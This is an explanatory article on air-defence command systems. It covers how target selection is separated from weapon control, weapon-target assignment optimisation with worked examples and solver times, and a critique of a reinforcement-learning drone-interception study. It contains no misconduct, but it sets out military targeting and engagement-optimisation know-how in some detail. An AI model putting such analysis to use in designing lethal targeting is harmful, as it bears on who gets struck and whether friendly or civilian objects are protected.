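# Separating target selection from interception control in military command systems: how it works and what it risks

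## What the two layers do and why they are kept apart

An air-defence system finds aircraft, missiles and drones that threaten a protected place and tries to stop them before they arrive. Engineers usually separate the decisions involved into two layers. In the *target-selection layer*, or high level, a person or program chooses which object each weapon should engage. The *control layer*, or low level, carries out that choice by aiming, steering and firing the weapon. The *interface* is the data and commands that pass between the layers, such as orders to engage going down and reports of empty launchers going up. An *effector* is anything that can stop a target, such as a gun, an interceptor missile or a laser.

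Military command systems separated target selection from interception control decades before machine learning entered the field. The separation matters more now because researchers have begun training neural networks to select targets, while leaving aiming and firing to existing equipment.

### One drone, from detection to result

Suppose a small quadcopter is flying towards a fuel depot. A US military handbook of June 2026, summarised in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026), gives the typical speed of such drones as 20 to 45 miles per hour. At 45 miles per hour, the drone covers about 20 metres a second, so a defender who notices it two kilometres away has about 100 seconds to respond.

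The first step is to detect the drone. Radar gives its range, direction and speed, cameras confirm it by sight or heat, microphones pick up its motors, and radio receivers pick up its control signal. No type of sensor is fully effective alone, according to the US Department of the Army's manual *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), so units combine several. A newer edition of the manual followed in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems' *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations* (2025).

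A single detection gives an object's location at one moment. The system joins successive locations into a *track*, a running record of the object's estimated position, speed and identity. The selection layer's only information about the drone is this track, so if the track is wrong, a sensible choice can still send a weapon at the wrong object.

Next, somebody has to establish whose drone it is. The Department of the Army distinguishes two methods. Procedural identification relies on where and when an object flies, for instance at a height and heading set aside for friendly aircraft. Positive identification relies on the object's own characteristics, such as how it looks or whether it answers *identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment, which queries aircraft by radio and recognises friendly replies. Both methods are less reliable for small drones, because many friendly ones carry no IFF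 and both sides may fly the same model.

Threat evaluation then estimates how likely the drone is to strike a particular protected asset. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual components, which are a model that classifies the object and a model that infers intent from behaviour such as its trajectory and its distance from the defended zone. If more objects are coming than the defences can handle, the most dangerous go to the top of the list. The last step of selection is *weapon-target assignment*, the mathematical problem of matching effectors to targets to minimise expected loss.

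Under Army doctrine, a person exercises judgement across these steps. The manual divides "decide" into two questions, whether there is a need to engage at all and, if so, by what method. Target selection ends once both questions are answered and an order pairs one effector with one track.

Control begins with that order. A gun has to turn towards the drone before it can shoot. Palmas (2025) built a simulator for a study of drone swarms, *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*. In it, each gun is either "chasing" (still turning) or "tracking" (locked on), and its weapon is "ready", "firing" or "charging". The gun can fire only when it is tracking and ready. A quarter-turn takes one second at the turning speed Palmas chose, so changing targets takes time even when the order arrives instantly.

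A guided missile needs control for longer. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army Patriot handbook, describes the sequence. A computer sends a launch command to the chosen launcher. The radar picks up the missile in flight, and a two-way data link opens between the missile and the ground. The computer steers the missile close to the target, where the missile's own seeker acquires it. The data link then runs at a faster rate while the missile flies to the intercept point, and the fuse arms at the proper time.

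The final step is to assess whether the interception worked. If the drone is still flying, its track goes back to the selection layer for another decision, a cycle that Pytlak and colleagues call shoot-look-shoot. The hit-or-miss report is therefore one of the most important messages sent up the interface.

### Why designers separate them

One reason to keep the layers apart is that each can then run at the rate its work requires. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated that a Patriot crew takes 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify a target, then about 20 seconds to select a launcher and load data into the missile. Aim must be corrected much more often than that. Palmas's simulator advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and in one step a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves two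 metres, several times the width of a small quadcopter. Revising the choice of target that often would gain little, and a gun that kept switching targets would lose its time to turning between them.

The combined problem is also very large. Palmas's scenario has 50 drones and four guns, which allows 50⁴, or 6.25 million, different assignments at a single moment. If the same program also had to pick one of ten horizontal and one of ten vertical turning speeds for each gun, there would be 100 million times as many options, and a new set at the next moment.

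Assigning weapons to targets is hard even on its own. The problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Pytlak and colleagues report that a case with 200 weapons and 200 targets, in the basic formulation, takes at least several tens of minutes. Recent reformulations handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets, so size alone no longer rules out good assignments. But they solve the static version of the problem, which ignores when a threat will come within range. This version represents the physics of each interception with a single number, the *kill probability*, which is the estimated chance that a given effector stops a given target. Much of the saving in computation comes from leaving the motion to the interception-control layer.

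Separation also lets one command system use many kinds of weapon. The US Navy learned the drawbacks of the alternative from three mid-twentieth-century missile systems, Talos, Terrier and Tartar. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) recounts that developers built them independently, that they remained largely disconnected, and that the resulting gaps led to the idea of Aegis, the integrated combat system that US cruisers and destroyers now carry.

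The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) takes the idea further. Its operations centres, radars and launchers share a fire-control network, and hardware kits connect older Patriot and Sentinel equipment to it, according to *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, a report from the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E. In one test, the system worked with Patriot interceptors and a new radar (MilitarySpot, 2024). In others, it engaged two surrogate drones and a surrogate cruise missile with a different weapon, the Indirect Fire Protection Capability, Military Embedded Systems reported. According to the developer's press release, *Tested and Trusted* (WebWire), the system had completed 34 successful flight tests by July 2026. A new effector still needs its own control layer and a network connection, but the Army does not have to build a new command system around it.

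The last reason is authority. A named person or post can approve or refuse an order that pairs a weapon with a track. In the Patriot crew that Bertuccelli describes, based on a newspaper interview, a tactical control officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. Commanders can also set limits in advance through what the Army calls weapon control status. Under "weapons free", units may engage any drone that they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may engage only those identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a proper order from above. A change from free to tight alters what the selection layer may choose but not how the guns are aimed. If one program handled both selection and interception, it would be much harder to find where such a rule applies.

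The Department of the Army acknowledges that a unit can respond faster by delegating engagement authority to lower levels, but accepts more risk of hitting a friendly drone when it does.

### A learned selector, and whether real systems look like it

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions based on observations is called a *policy*, and it is often a neural network. In Palmas's study, the observations are noisy drone positions, estimates of each drone's explosive power, and the angle and state of each gun. The action is a choice of one drone for each gun, and the policy never issues a turning command. The reward is zero unless a drone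 strikes a protected zone, in which case it is negative, in proportion to the drone's explosive power and the zone's value. Palmas trained the policy for 80 million simulated steps.

Palmas defends this design partly by arguing that separating "which drone to neutralize" from "how to intercept" matches the way most command-and-control systems are built. Palmas cites no source for this claim, and three American systems support it to different degrees.

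Aegis fits this two-layer division well. In *Like a high beam in the dark*, Watermolen (2025) describes how a subsystem called Command and Decision merges sensor data into tracks, operators select a weapon, and the Weapon Control System then calculates timing, intercept points and firing parameters. For some missiles, the Mark 99 fire control system lights up the target with a radio beam that the missile follows, which a Navy engineer quoted by Watermolen compares to a car's high beams. *AN/SPY-1 Radar System*, a text on the ship's main radar and related systems, describes the Weapon Control System as the interface between Command and Decision and fire control. But the two layers are not fully separate. The same radar supplies the tracks and guides missiles in mid-flight, and *Aegis Combat System*, a page from the Navy engineering centre NSWC Port Hueneme, stresses that the Navy designed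 the launcher, software, radar and displays as one integrated system.

Patriot fits this two-layer pattern less well. It has two levels of command, with a battalion centre coordinating several batteries that each have their own control station. The battalion and the brigade above it use one voice circuit for identification and another for engagement. But in the battery's station, a single weapons control computer processes the tracks that the crew or the system uses to assess targets, sends the launch command and steers the missile, so the two functions are not divided between separate machines. A human decision does not always separate them either. Bertuccelli describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the computer queries the crew and waits for a response, and an automatic mode, in which it engages without them.

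In IBCS, the command system and the weapons are physically separate and connected by a network, but the command system does more than select targets. In the December 2024 test, according to MilitarySpot, the radar detected, tracked and classified the targets, and IBCS "determined engagement solutions" before the interceptors flew.

So the claim holds as a description of functions, although three systems from one country cannot establish what "most" systems do. Target selection in fielded systems can still use some information about motion. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for technical manuals, requires a description of how a combat system pairs threats with weapons, including each weapon's reaction time, its engagement envelope (the region in which it can reach a target) and the zones into which it must not fire. These summarize what the control layer can do. Palmas's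 policy receives each gun's direction and whether it is locked on, but no such summary, so it has to learn the effects of turning speed in training.

### What each layer takes for granted

Separation makes each layer easier to build and test. Engineers can run a target selector through thousands of simulated raids without firing a weapon, and they can test a gun's aiming on a practice target. Each test, however, needs a stand-in for the missing layer. The selector's designers assume that an effector can reach its target in the time available, that it will turn as fast as expected, and that the kill probabilities are about right. The control layer's designers assume that the track belongs to a real object, that the object is hostile, and that the order is still current when the weapon fires. These assumptions are reasonable, but one of them may be false and neither layer may have the information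 to detect the error, in which case a missile could fly accurately towards a friendly aircraft.

Testing the layers together is the obvious remedy, but it is slow and expensive. Live trials can cover only a few situations, so testers also rely on simulations of each connected sensor and weapon, and those simulations need checking too. In November 2023 the Army ran a test campaign in which IBCS supported the assessment of its new radar. DOT&E judged the campaign inadequate for assessing operational effectiveness because the radar's simulation tools were immature and not yet accredited. The office added that every further sensor and weapon the Army connects will need its own validated model. The ease of attaching new equipment is one of the best arguments for separating the layers, but each addition requires more testing.

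## How the target-selection layer calculates an assignment

The target-selection layer chooses between incoming objects using estimates of how much harm each object is likely to do and how likely each effector is to stop it. The harm estimates come from threat evaluation. An optimisation program then combines both sets of estimates into an assignment.

### Putting a value on each threat

Threat evaluation ranks aircraft by the danger they pose to each defended asset. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) describes two criteria that defenders typically apply, capability and intent. Capability is an aircraft's ability to do damage, judged from evidence such as its weapons, the size of its formation and its distance from the asset. Intent is the will to do damage. Operators infer it from the aircraft's speed, heading and height relative to the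 asset, from fire-control radar emissions, and from movements that resemble a known method of attack.

Capability is fairly easy to assess, but judgements of intent are often subjective. A tracking program can search near an aircraft's last position, because the aircraft can move only so far between radar sweeps, but evidence about a pilot's intentions may come from far away or long before. Roux and van Vuuren therefore call threat evaluation in ground-based air defence a poorly defined process, while weapon assignment has a well-documented mathematical literature.

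*Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) proposed running simple and complex models side by side and phasing in the complex ones as reliable data became available. The models' results depend strongly on track accuracy and update rate, especially in probabilistic models. The list of threats can also grow during a raid, for example when an aircraft releases a missile from a distance. The missile becomes a separate threat, and the aircraft may remain one.

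The optimiser has to account for the value of what a missile might hit as well as the likelihood of a hit, because a hit on an empty field matters less than a hit on a power station. *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I* (Hosein and Athans, 1990) treats these separately, giving each missile a probability of destroying the asset it is aimed at and each asset a value. When a single missile is heading for an asset, multiplying the two gives the expected loss if nobody intercepts it. An expected loss of 10 could therefore come from a missile certain to destroy an asset worth 10, or from one with an even chance of destroying an asset worth 20.

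Engineers can check the probability against evidence, but the value of the asset is a human judgement about what to protect, such as whether a hospital should count for more than a fuel depot. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) notes that target values often express only relative importance. Relative values are enough for the basic problem, because doubling every value leaves the best assignment unchanged.

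### The assignment formula

Mobility Engineering Technology's *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments* credits the original model to Manne in 1958. In its usual form, the task is to choose the assignment that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $j$ numbers the threats and $i$ numbers the effectors. $V_j$ is the value of threat $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the kill probability, the chance that effector $i$ stops threat $j$ if fired at it. The decision $x_{ij}$ is 1 if effector $i$ is assigned to threat $j$ and 0 otherwise. Each effector can be assigned to only one threat. $\sum$ means "add up over all threats", and $\prod$ means "multiply over all effectors".

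If $x_{ij}$ is 0, the factor for that effector equals 1 and does not change the product. If $x_{ij}$ is 1, the factor is the chance that the effector fails. The product is therefore the chance that a threat survives everything fired at it, and the sum is the expected loss.

Suppose a defender has two effectors, A and B, and faces two threats worth 10 and 6. Each shot has a kill probability of 0.8, so it fails with probability 0.2.

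| Assignment | Loss from first threat | Loss from second threat | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on first, B on second | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 3.2 |
| B on first, A on second | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Both on first | 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Both on second | 10 | 6 × 0.04 = 0.24 | 10.24 |

The best assignment sends one effector to each threat, and it makes no difference which effector goes to which threat. Assigning two effectors to the same threat is worse because the second shot adds less than the first. The first shot at the more valuable threat cuts the expected loss by 8 and the second by only 1.6, while sending that second effector to the other threat would cut it by 4.8.

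Changing the threats' values can reverse this result. With these kill probabilities, sending both effectors at the first threat is better whenever that threat is worth more than five times the second. If a commander lowered the second threat's value from 6 to 1.5, sending both at the first would leave an expected loss of 1.9, against 2.3 for splitting them. The second threat would then go unopposed, even though the weapons and flight paths had not changed.

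The basic version also fires every effector. Pytlak and colleagues point out that nobody does this in practice when weapons greatly outnumber threats. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of each weapon to the sum. If each shot in the example cost 5 on the same scale, the defender would fire once at the first threat and let the second through, because stopping it would save only 4.8. Relative asset values are then no longer enough, because somebody has to state how many interceptors an asset is worth.

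A commander may also want to be nearly certain of stopping one particular threat. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, adds a limit on the chance that a chosen threat survives. A 5% limit on the first threat would force the defender to send both effectors at it, because sending one leaves a 20% chance of survival. The expected loss would double to 6.4.

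### When several missiles share a target

Assigning a value to each threat works less well when many missiles are heading for the same place, because stopping nine out of ten may not save it. Hosein and Athans therefore also study a version that assigns values to the defended assets and maximises the expected value of those that survive.

Hosein and Athans, in *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, give an example with ten equally valuable assets, ten missiles aimed at each, and 200 interceptors that each have a kill probability of 0.6. Any missile that gets through destroys its asset. If the defence spreads its interceptors evenly, it sends two at every missile and stops each missile with probability 0.84. The probability that it stops all ten missiles aimed at an asset is then about 0.17, so fewer than two assets survive on average. The best plan in a single exchange abandons five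 assets and sends four interceptors at each missile aimed at the other five, which saves 3.9 assets on average.

This is known as a preferential defence. It requires the defender to know where each missile will land, which is difficult to determine through threat evaluation. Because the ten assets are equally valuable, the formula provides no basis for choosing which five to abandon.

### Where motion enters

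The formula has no term for position, speed or turning rate. An incoming object's motion has already influenced $V_j$, because threat evaluation used its course to estimate what it might hit. The motion of the defender's own guns and missiles can affect the assignment only through $p_{ij}$.

Mammadov and colleagues set the kill probability to zero when a target is outside an effector's range. Norkin uses a separate probability for each combination of weapon position and target position. In the two-threat example, A and B are interchangeable only because all four probabilities are equal. If A could not turn towards the second threat in time, B would be the better choice for that threat.

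The assignment depends heavily on the kill probability, which has to reflect whether the gun can turn quickly enough, whether the missile has the range, and whether the weapon works once it arrives. Errors in this probability can greatly change the expected loss. If every kill probability in the example were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the expected loss from splitting the effectors would fall by half, to 1.6. Hosein and Athans likewise found that the result was very sensitive to kill probabilities above 0.5.

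Multiplying the chances of failure also assumes that shots succeed or fail independently. Two interceptors guided by the same faulty track may well miss for the same reason. In the extreme case, where both hit or both miss, the threat has a 20% chance of surviving two shots, the same as for one, while the formula gives 4%.

### Why a hard problem can still have fast exact answers

With two effectors and two threats, a person can list all the assignments and pick the best. For larger numbers, one shortcut is to make the single assignment that saves the most, then repeat with the remaining effectors. Hosein and Athans proved that this greedy rule is optimal when the savings from different targets add up and each extra effector on a target saves less than the one before. The basic formula meets those conditions if the effectors are interchangeable.

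The greedy rule can fail badly when weapons differ in their chances of destroying the same target. In an example from Glazebrook and Washburn, two targets are each worth 1. The first weapon is certain to destroy target one and has a 0.9 chance of destroying target two. The second weapon has a 0.9 chance of destroying target one and cannot hurt target two. The greedy rule assigns the first weapon to target one because that kill is certain, which leaves the second weapon with nothing useful to do. The expected value destroyed is 1. Assigning the first weapon to target two and the second to target one raises it to 1.8.

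Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, though nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it still allows exact solutions to many large problems that arise in practice and good approximate solutions to others. The version that puts values on assets is more difficult, and Hosein and Athans wrote in 1990 that its properties "rule out any hope of obtaining efficient optimal algorithms."

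Methods for solving the basic formula have improved rapidly. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2007) reports exact solutions for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and almost optimal ones for 200 of each within a few seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) handles 10,000 of each on a laptop.

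In their method, the program chooses one "pattern" for each threat, meaning a complete set of effectors to send at it, instead of deciding separately whether each effector goes to each threat. The program can calculate the expected loss from each pattern in advance, which removes the product and makes the total a simple sum. In the example, the first threat has four patterns, with an expected loss of 2 for A alone, 2 for B alone, 0.4 for both and 10 for neither.

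200 effectors allow 2²⁰⁰ patterns for every threat, so the program starts with a few patterns and solves an easier version of the problem that permits fractions of a pattern. That solution gives a penalty for using each effector, and the program uses these penalties to look for a new pattern that would lower the total loss. It repeats this until no such pattern exists. If fractions remain, it adds constraints or splits the problem into smaller cases. The easier version also gives a close estimate of the lowest loss possible, so the program can discard most alternatives without examining them.

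Pytlak and colleagues ran their own implementation of this method on six cores of a desktop computer.

| Threats | Effectors | Solution time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.1 seconds |
| 400 | 400 | 0.5 seconds |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 22 seconds |
| 5,000 | 7,500 | 1,169 seconds |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 41 seconds |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 184 seconds |

The problem in the first row takes at least several tens of minutes to solve in the original formulation. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, since 5,000 threats with 7,500 effectors took six times as long as 10,000 of each. Having more effectors than threats makes the problem harder because the program must also choose which threats get a second effector. The four largest cases were synthetic, and all but the one with 10,000 threats and 5,000 effectors included groups of identical weapons. To save time, the program can also round off a few remaining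 fractions. Rounding does not guarantee the best answer, although Pytlak and colleagues report that the result is typically very close.

Mammadov and colleagues still call exact methods impractical for large real-world problems, but these times contradict that when one computer has all the data. They are right, though, that units spread over a wide area may each know only their own weapons and the targets they can see, and that sending everything to a central computer takes time and creates a single point of failure. In their method, each unit bids the amount by which its weapon would reduce the expected loss, and the units settle conflicts by exchanging messages. In the two-threat example, A and B would both bid 8 for the first threat, and the loser would then do best by bidding 4.8 for the second.

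### Deciding again after each shot

All of these run times are for *static assignment*, in which the defender commits every effector in a single exchange. In *dynamic assignment*, the defender fires in stages and can use the results of one stage to plan the next.

Checking the result of each shot before firing again saves ammunition. Glazebrook and Washburn consider a weapon with a kill probability of 0.9. Firing two shots at once gives a 0.99 chance of destroying the target. Firing once, checking, and firing again only if the first shot missed gives the same chance but uses 1.1 shots on average instead of 2.

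It also reduces the expected loss in the two-threat example. The defender fires A at the first threat and waits for the result. If A hits, the defender fires B at the second threat, and the expected loss is 1.2. If A misses, the best choice is to fire B at the first threat again, and the expected loss is 8. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes average 2.56, compared with 3.2 when A and B fire at once. But this works only if B still has time to fire after the defender sees A's result. Motion therefore affects a dynamic problem in a second way, by determining how many chances the defender has to shoot before the threats arrive. Pytlak and colleagues take these time intervals as given.

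A fully optimal plan has to cover every combination of hits and misses. With 100 threats, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of survivors, or about 10³⁰. Pytlak and colleagues avoid planning for all of them by using *receding-horizon control*. At the start of each interval, the program lists the surviving threats and unused effectors and plans for all the remaining intervals. The defender carries out only the first part of the plan and observes the results, and then the program plans again.

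The method can handle targets that appear over time by adding them to the list at the next round of planning, but the plan makes no allowance for threats that have not yet appeared. Pytlak and colleagues give new arrivals as a reason for studying the dynamic problem, yet they added no threats after the first interval in their tests. Their results therefore measure only the benefit of seeing which shots worked.

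The largest test had 400 threats, 400 effectors and three intervals. Planning took an average of 2 to 3 seconds for the first interval and less than a second for each of the others. About 40 threats survived under either method, but their total value averaged about 1,300 with dynamic assignment, compared with 2,458 with static assignment. The gain was almost as large when kill probabilities stayed constant, so it came from observing the results between shots rather than from waiting for shots with a higher kill probability.

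Checking the results of earlier shots brought no clear improvement with 20 effectors against 80 threats. This is probably because a defender with so few weapons has a new target for every shot, whether or not the last shot hit.

In these tests, the program always received correct information about which threats had survived, but real damage reports can be wrong. Suppose a shot has an 80% chance of destroying its target and the damage report is right 90% of the time. If the report is "still flying", there is a 31% chance that the target is already destroyed and another shot would be wasted.

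Glazebrook and Washburn describe Manor and Kress's finding that, when shots are identical and a kill may go unconfirmed, the best policy is to shoot wherever the immediate gain is largest. This leads to frequent switching between targets, which Glazebrook and Washburn call "a regrettable tendency when speed is important." A gun that needs a second to make a quarter-turn loses time when it switches, but the model has no term for this delay.

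### What is left for learning to improve

A learned selector offers little advantage over an exact solver on the static problem at the sizes used in published simulations. Pytlak and colleagues solved a case with 20 effectors and 80 threats in about five milliseconds. Palmas's simulator, with four guns and 50 drones, advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so an exact solver could probably recalculate the whole assignment at every step.

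There is more room for learning in planning for an uncertain future. Pytlak and colleagues leave open the version of the dynamic problem that accounts for chance. They also describe work from 2000 that used a form of reinforcement learning to decide how many interceptors to fire now and how many to keep for later attacks. Problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets took several hours. A trained policy can respond quickly because most of the computation happens during training.

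A learned model could also supply inputs to an exact solver, for example by estimating intent from a track or how a gun's current direction affects its chance of a hit. It could not learn what the assets are worth, because a person has to put those values into the training reward first, as Palmas did.

A fair test of a learned policy compares it with an exact solver that recalculates at every step using good estimates of kill probability. The policy may do worse than that solver even if it beats a simple rule, such as shooting at the nearest drone.

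## What learned target selectors have achieved in simulation

Palmas trained a policy that allowed 18% less damage than a hand-written rule over 500 simulated drone raids. Based on the published settings, some of that gain may come from the rule being badly designed, and some from motion information that the policy received but the rule did not use.

### Fifty drones against four guns

The raids take place in a box 200 metres long, 200 metres wide and 50 metres high. Fifty drones start at one end, four guns stand in a row across the middle, and three circular zones with values of 2, 5 and 10 lie behind them. The drones fly at 10, 20 or 30 metres a second along routes that the simulator fixes in advance, so they do not react to gunfire. On a direct course, the fastest would arrive in four or five seconds and the slowest in 12 to 16.

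Each gun takes time to turn and needs half a second to recharge after a shot. Its chance of a hit depends on how close its line of aim passes to the drone's true position. The defender has only an estimate of that position, typically off by 25 centimetres for a large drone and 75 for a small one.

Estimates of explosive power are much less reliable. The simulated sensor labels a high-power drone correctly 70% of the time and a medium-power drone only 40% of the time. Since only a tenth of the drones are high-power, most "high" labels are wrong. Out of 100 drones, about 22 would be labeled "high", but only 7 of those would be high-power.

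Palmas calculates the penalty for each strike by multiplying explosive power by zone value, then divides it by the damage the raid would do if every drone arrived. A damage score of 41% means the raid did 41% of that maximum damage.

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Palmas discounted later rewards slightly, so damage ten seconds from now counts 82% as much as damage now. Training therefore favors dealing with a slow, heavily armed drone before it gets close.

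For each gun, the policy outputs a probability for every drone. As a raid goes on, more of these choices become useless because the drones have crashed or the guns have destroyed them. *Action masking* sets the probability of each useless choice to zero and scales up the others. If the network gives three drones probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is down, the mask changes them to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. With masking, the policy reached its final level of performance with about a tenth as much simulated experience.

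Palmas's mask removes only drones that are no longer flying. A drone that a gun cannot turn towards in time stays on the list, and the policy has to learn to avoid it. The mask also relies on accurate information about which drones are still flying. The simulator adds errors to position, size and explosive power, but apparently not to this information, so the policy gets perfect hit-or-miss reports. The rule benefits too, because its formula uses the same information to rank inactive drones last.

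### The measured gain

| Average over 500 raids | Hand-written rule | Trained policy | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 50.34% | 41.30% | −18% |
| Time guns spent locked on | 52.87% | 65.59% | +24% |
| Weapon use | 54.35% | 62.79% | +16% |

These figures come from the September 2025 version of the paper. Palmas reports a larger gain on an earlier project page, with average damage falling from 52.14% to 40.70%, a relative reduction of about 22%.

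The 500 raids consist of 100 for each of five random seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. Changing the seed changes the raid, but it does not show how much the result would vary if Palmas retrained the policy from scratch, and the paper describes only one final policy.

The simulated attacks still caused 41% of the possible damage. Palmas says, plausibly, that four guns cannot protect everything in this scenario, but does not estimate the lowest damage they could achieve. The 41% result could therefore be close to the best possible or far from it.

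Guns that stay locked on longer get more chances to shoot, so the second and third rows of the table probably explain part of the first. But across individual raids, Palmas found only a weak correlation between damage and either measure. Which drones the guns shot at probably mattered too.

### A rule that favours the least valuable zone

The rule gives each drone a score, and the drone with the lowest score comes first. Leaving out a final rescaling and the penalty for inactive drones, the score for drone $i$ is

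$$w_i = \frac{1}{e_i}\sum_{j} \frac{d_{ij}}{v_j r_j}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance from the drone to zone $j$, $v_j$ is the zone's value, $r_j$ is its radius, and $e_i$ is the drone's explosive power, from 1 to 3. A drone with more explosive power gets a lower score and so a higher priority.

The formula puts drones near the least valuable zone at the top of the list. It adds up a drone's distances to all three zones, not just the one it is approaching, and divides each distance by the zone's value and radius. A metre of distance from the least valuable zone therefore adds ten times as much to the score as a metre from the most valuable one.

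Applying the formula to Palmas's own settings, with a low-power drone just above the centre of each zone, shows the effect clearly.

| Drone is about to hit | Zone radius | Score | Priority under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone with value 2 | 10 m | 0.92 | First |
| Zone with value 10 | 20 m | 2.95 | Second |
| Zone with value 5 | 30 m | 5.34 | Third |

Even a high-power drone above the most valuable zone, which scores 0.98, ranks behind a low-power drone above the least valuable zone. On the same 1-to-3 scale, the high-power drone would do 15 times as much damage.

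If the released code follows the printed formula, the policy beat a rule that often protects the wrong zone. A rule that used only the nearest zone would avoid this fault and take a few minutes to write. Only a test against that rule would show how much of the 18% advantage remains.

### Information about motion

Palmas describes the design as "abstracting away from the low-level control or kinematics of drones and effectors". This is true of the policy's output, which contains no turn commands, but not of its input, which includes each gun's angles and state and the drones' positions at several recent steps. The policy can work out the drones' speed and heading from those positions.

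The rule's formula uses none of this. Suppose two equally dangerous drones are on opposite sides of a gun. The policy can choose the one the gun is already pointing at and avoid a long turn, but the formula gives both drones the same score wherever the gun points. The formula also gives every gun the same ranking of drones, although Palmas's project page mentions an extra step that keeps too many guns from targeting one drone. The 24% increase in locked-on time is what one would expect if the policy avoids unnecessary turns.

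The drones' recent positions may matter just as much, because they show where each drone is heading. In one passage of the paper, every drone aims for a protected zone, but in another, impact points are spread evenly over the target area, and the three zones cover only about 22% of it. If the second description is right, almost four in five drones would land harmlessly, and a selector that used recent positions to identify them would save many shots. The rule cannot do this because it uses only current positions.

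However, the network diagram on the project page shows an input of only 150 numbers, with a label that refers to distances between drones and zones. That is exactly one number for each pairing of 50 drones with three zones, which leaves none for the guns. The inputs listed in the paper come to at least 474 numbers. If the smaller network produced the 22% gain that Palmas reports on the same page, then a policy with no information about the guns' current state also beat the rule. It could still have learned in training that frequent switching between targets leads to more damage, because the simulated guns lose time when they turn.

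Two further tests would separate these explanations.

| Selector | Without gun angles and states | With gun angles and states |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 50.34% damage | Not tested |
| Trained policy | No clear result | 41.30% damage |

The first test would correct the rule's zone weights and add the time each gun needs to turn towards each drone. If damage under this better rule fell to about 41%, the policy's advantage would come from better information and sensible weights, which engineers can supply without training a policy. A stronger test would use an exact solver with turning times built into its kill probabilities.

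The second test would be to retrain the policy without the gun angles and states. If damage stayed near 41%, that information would have contributed little, but if damage rose towards 50%, it would account for most of the gain. Other researchers could run both tests because Palmas released the simulator and the training code.

### Other guns and other sites

Palmas argues that the abstraction lets the policy "generalize across hardware and platform types". The experiment does not test this, because each gun had the same position, turning speed and recharge time in every raid.

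The policy's inputs also exclude those numbers and the zones' positions and values, so training has to build them all into the network's weights. If a crew moved a gun, replaced it with a slower one or decided that the hospital now mattered more than the fuel depot, the policy's inputs would not directly show the change, whereas an exact solver could account for it once given the new numbers.

The paper also claims that the policy adapts to different attack densities and layouts without retraining. The drones' starting points and routes did vary, so the policy can handle new raids. But every raid had 50 drones and the same three zones. A simple first check of how it handles other changes would be to halve the guns' turning speed and run the trained policy again.

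### What the raids leave out

Every object in the simulated sky is a hostile drone, so the policy never has to identify anything and can never lose reward by choosing a friendly drone or an ambulance helicopter. If an engineer added a friendly aircraft to the list of tracks, the policy would have no input marking it as friendly and no training that discouraged attacking it.

The policy also has no option to hold fire, because it has to pick one of the drones still flying for each gun. The network in the diagram has 200 outputs, 50 for each of the four guns, which leaves none for "no target", although Palmas writes on the project page that the agent learned to "hold fire when interception was unlikely". The policy could delay a shot only indirectly, by sending a gun towards a distant drone so that the gun was still turning.

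The reward does not penalize missed shots, wherever they land. The guns stand between the drones' starting area and the protected zones and can turn in a full circle, so they can fire back over the places they are defending. The reward also counts a drone destroyed directly above a zone as a complete success, although the wreckage and perhaps the explosive would fall on the people below.

Firing has no penalty in this simulation, so there is rarely a reason to wait. High weapon use is therefore a good sign here, but it might be a bad one for a crew with limited ammunition in the middle of a city. Palmas leaves decoys, stealth drones and coordinated attacks to future work. The paper presents the policy as an aid to human operators, although the policy makes four new choices every tenth of a second.

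### Comparisons in other studies

A fairer comparison gives both methods the same information about motion. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Decentralized Weapon-Target Assignment and Guidance*, Merkulov, Iceland and colleagues (2024) defined the assignment problem in terms of the interceptors' physical limits and tried to solve it with both reinforcement learning and a greedy search. Each interceptor chooses its own target. Its policy receives the other interceptors' chances of success and the targets it can reach, which a formula calculates from an approximation of its motion. The reward depends on the whole team's performance, so an interceptor gains little by chasing a target that another will probably destroy.

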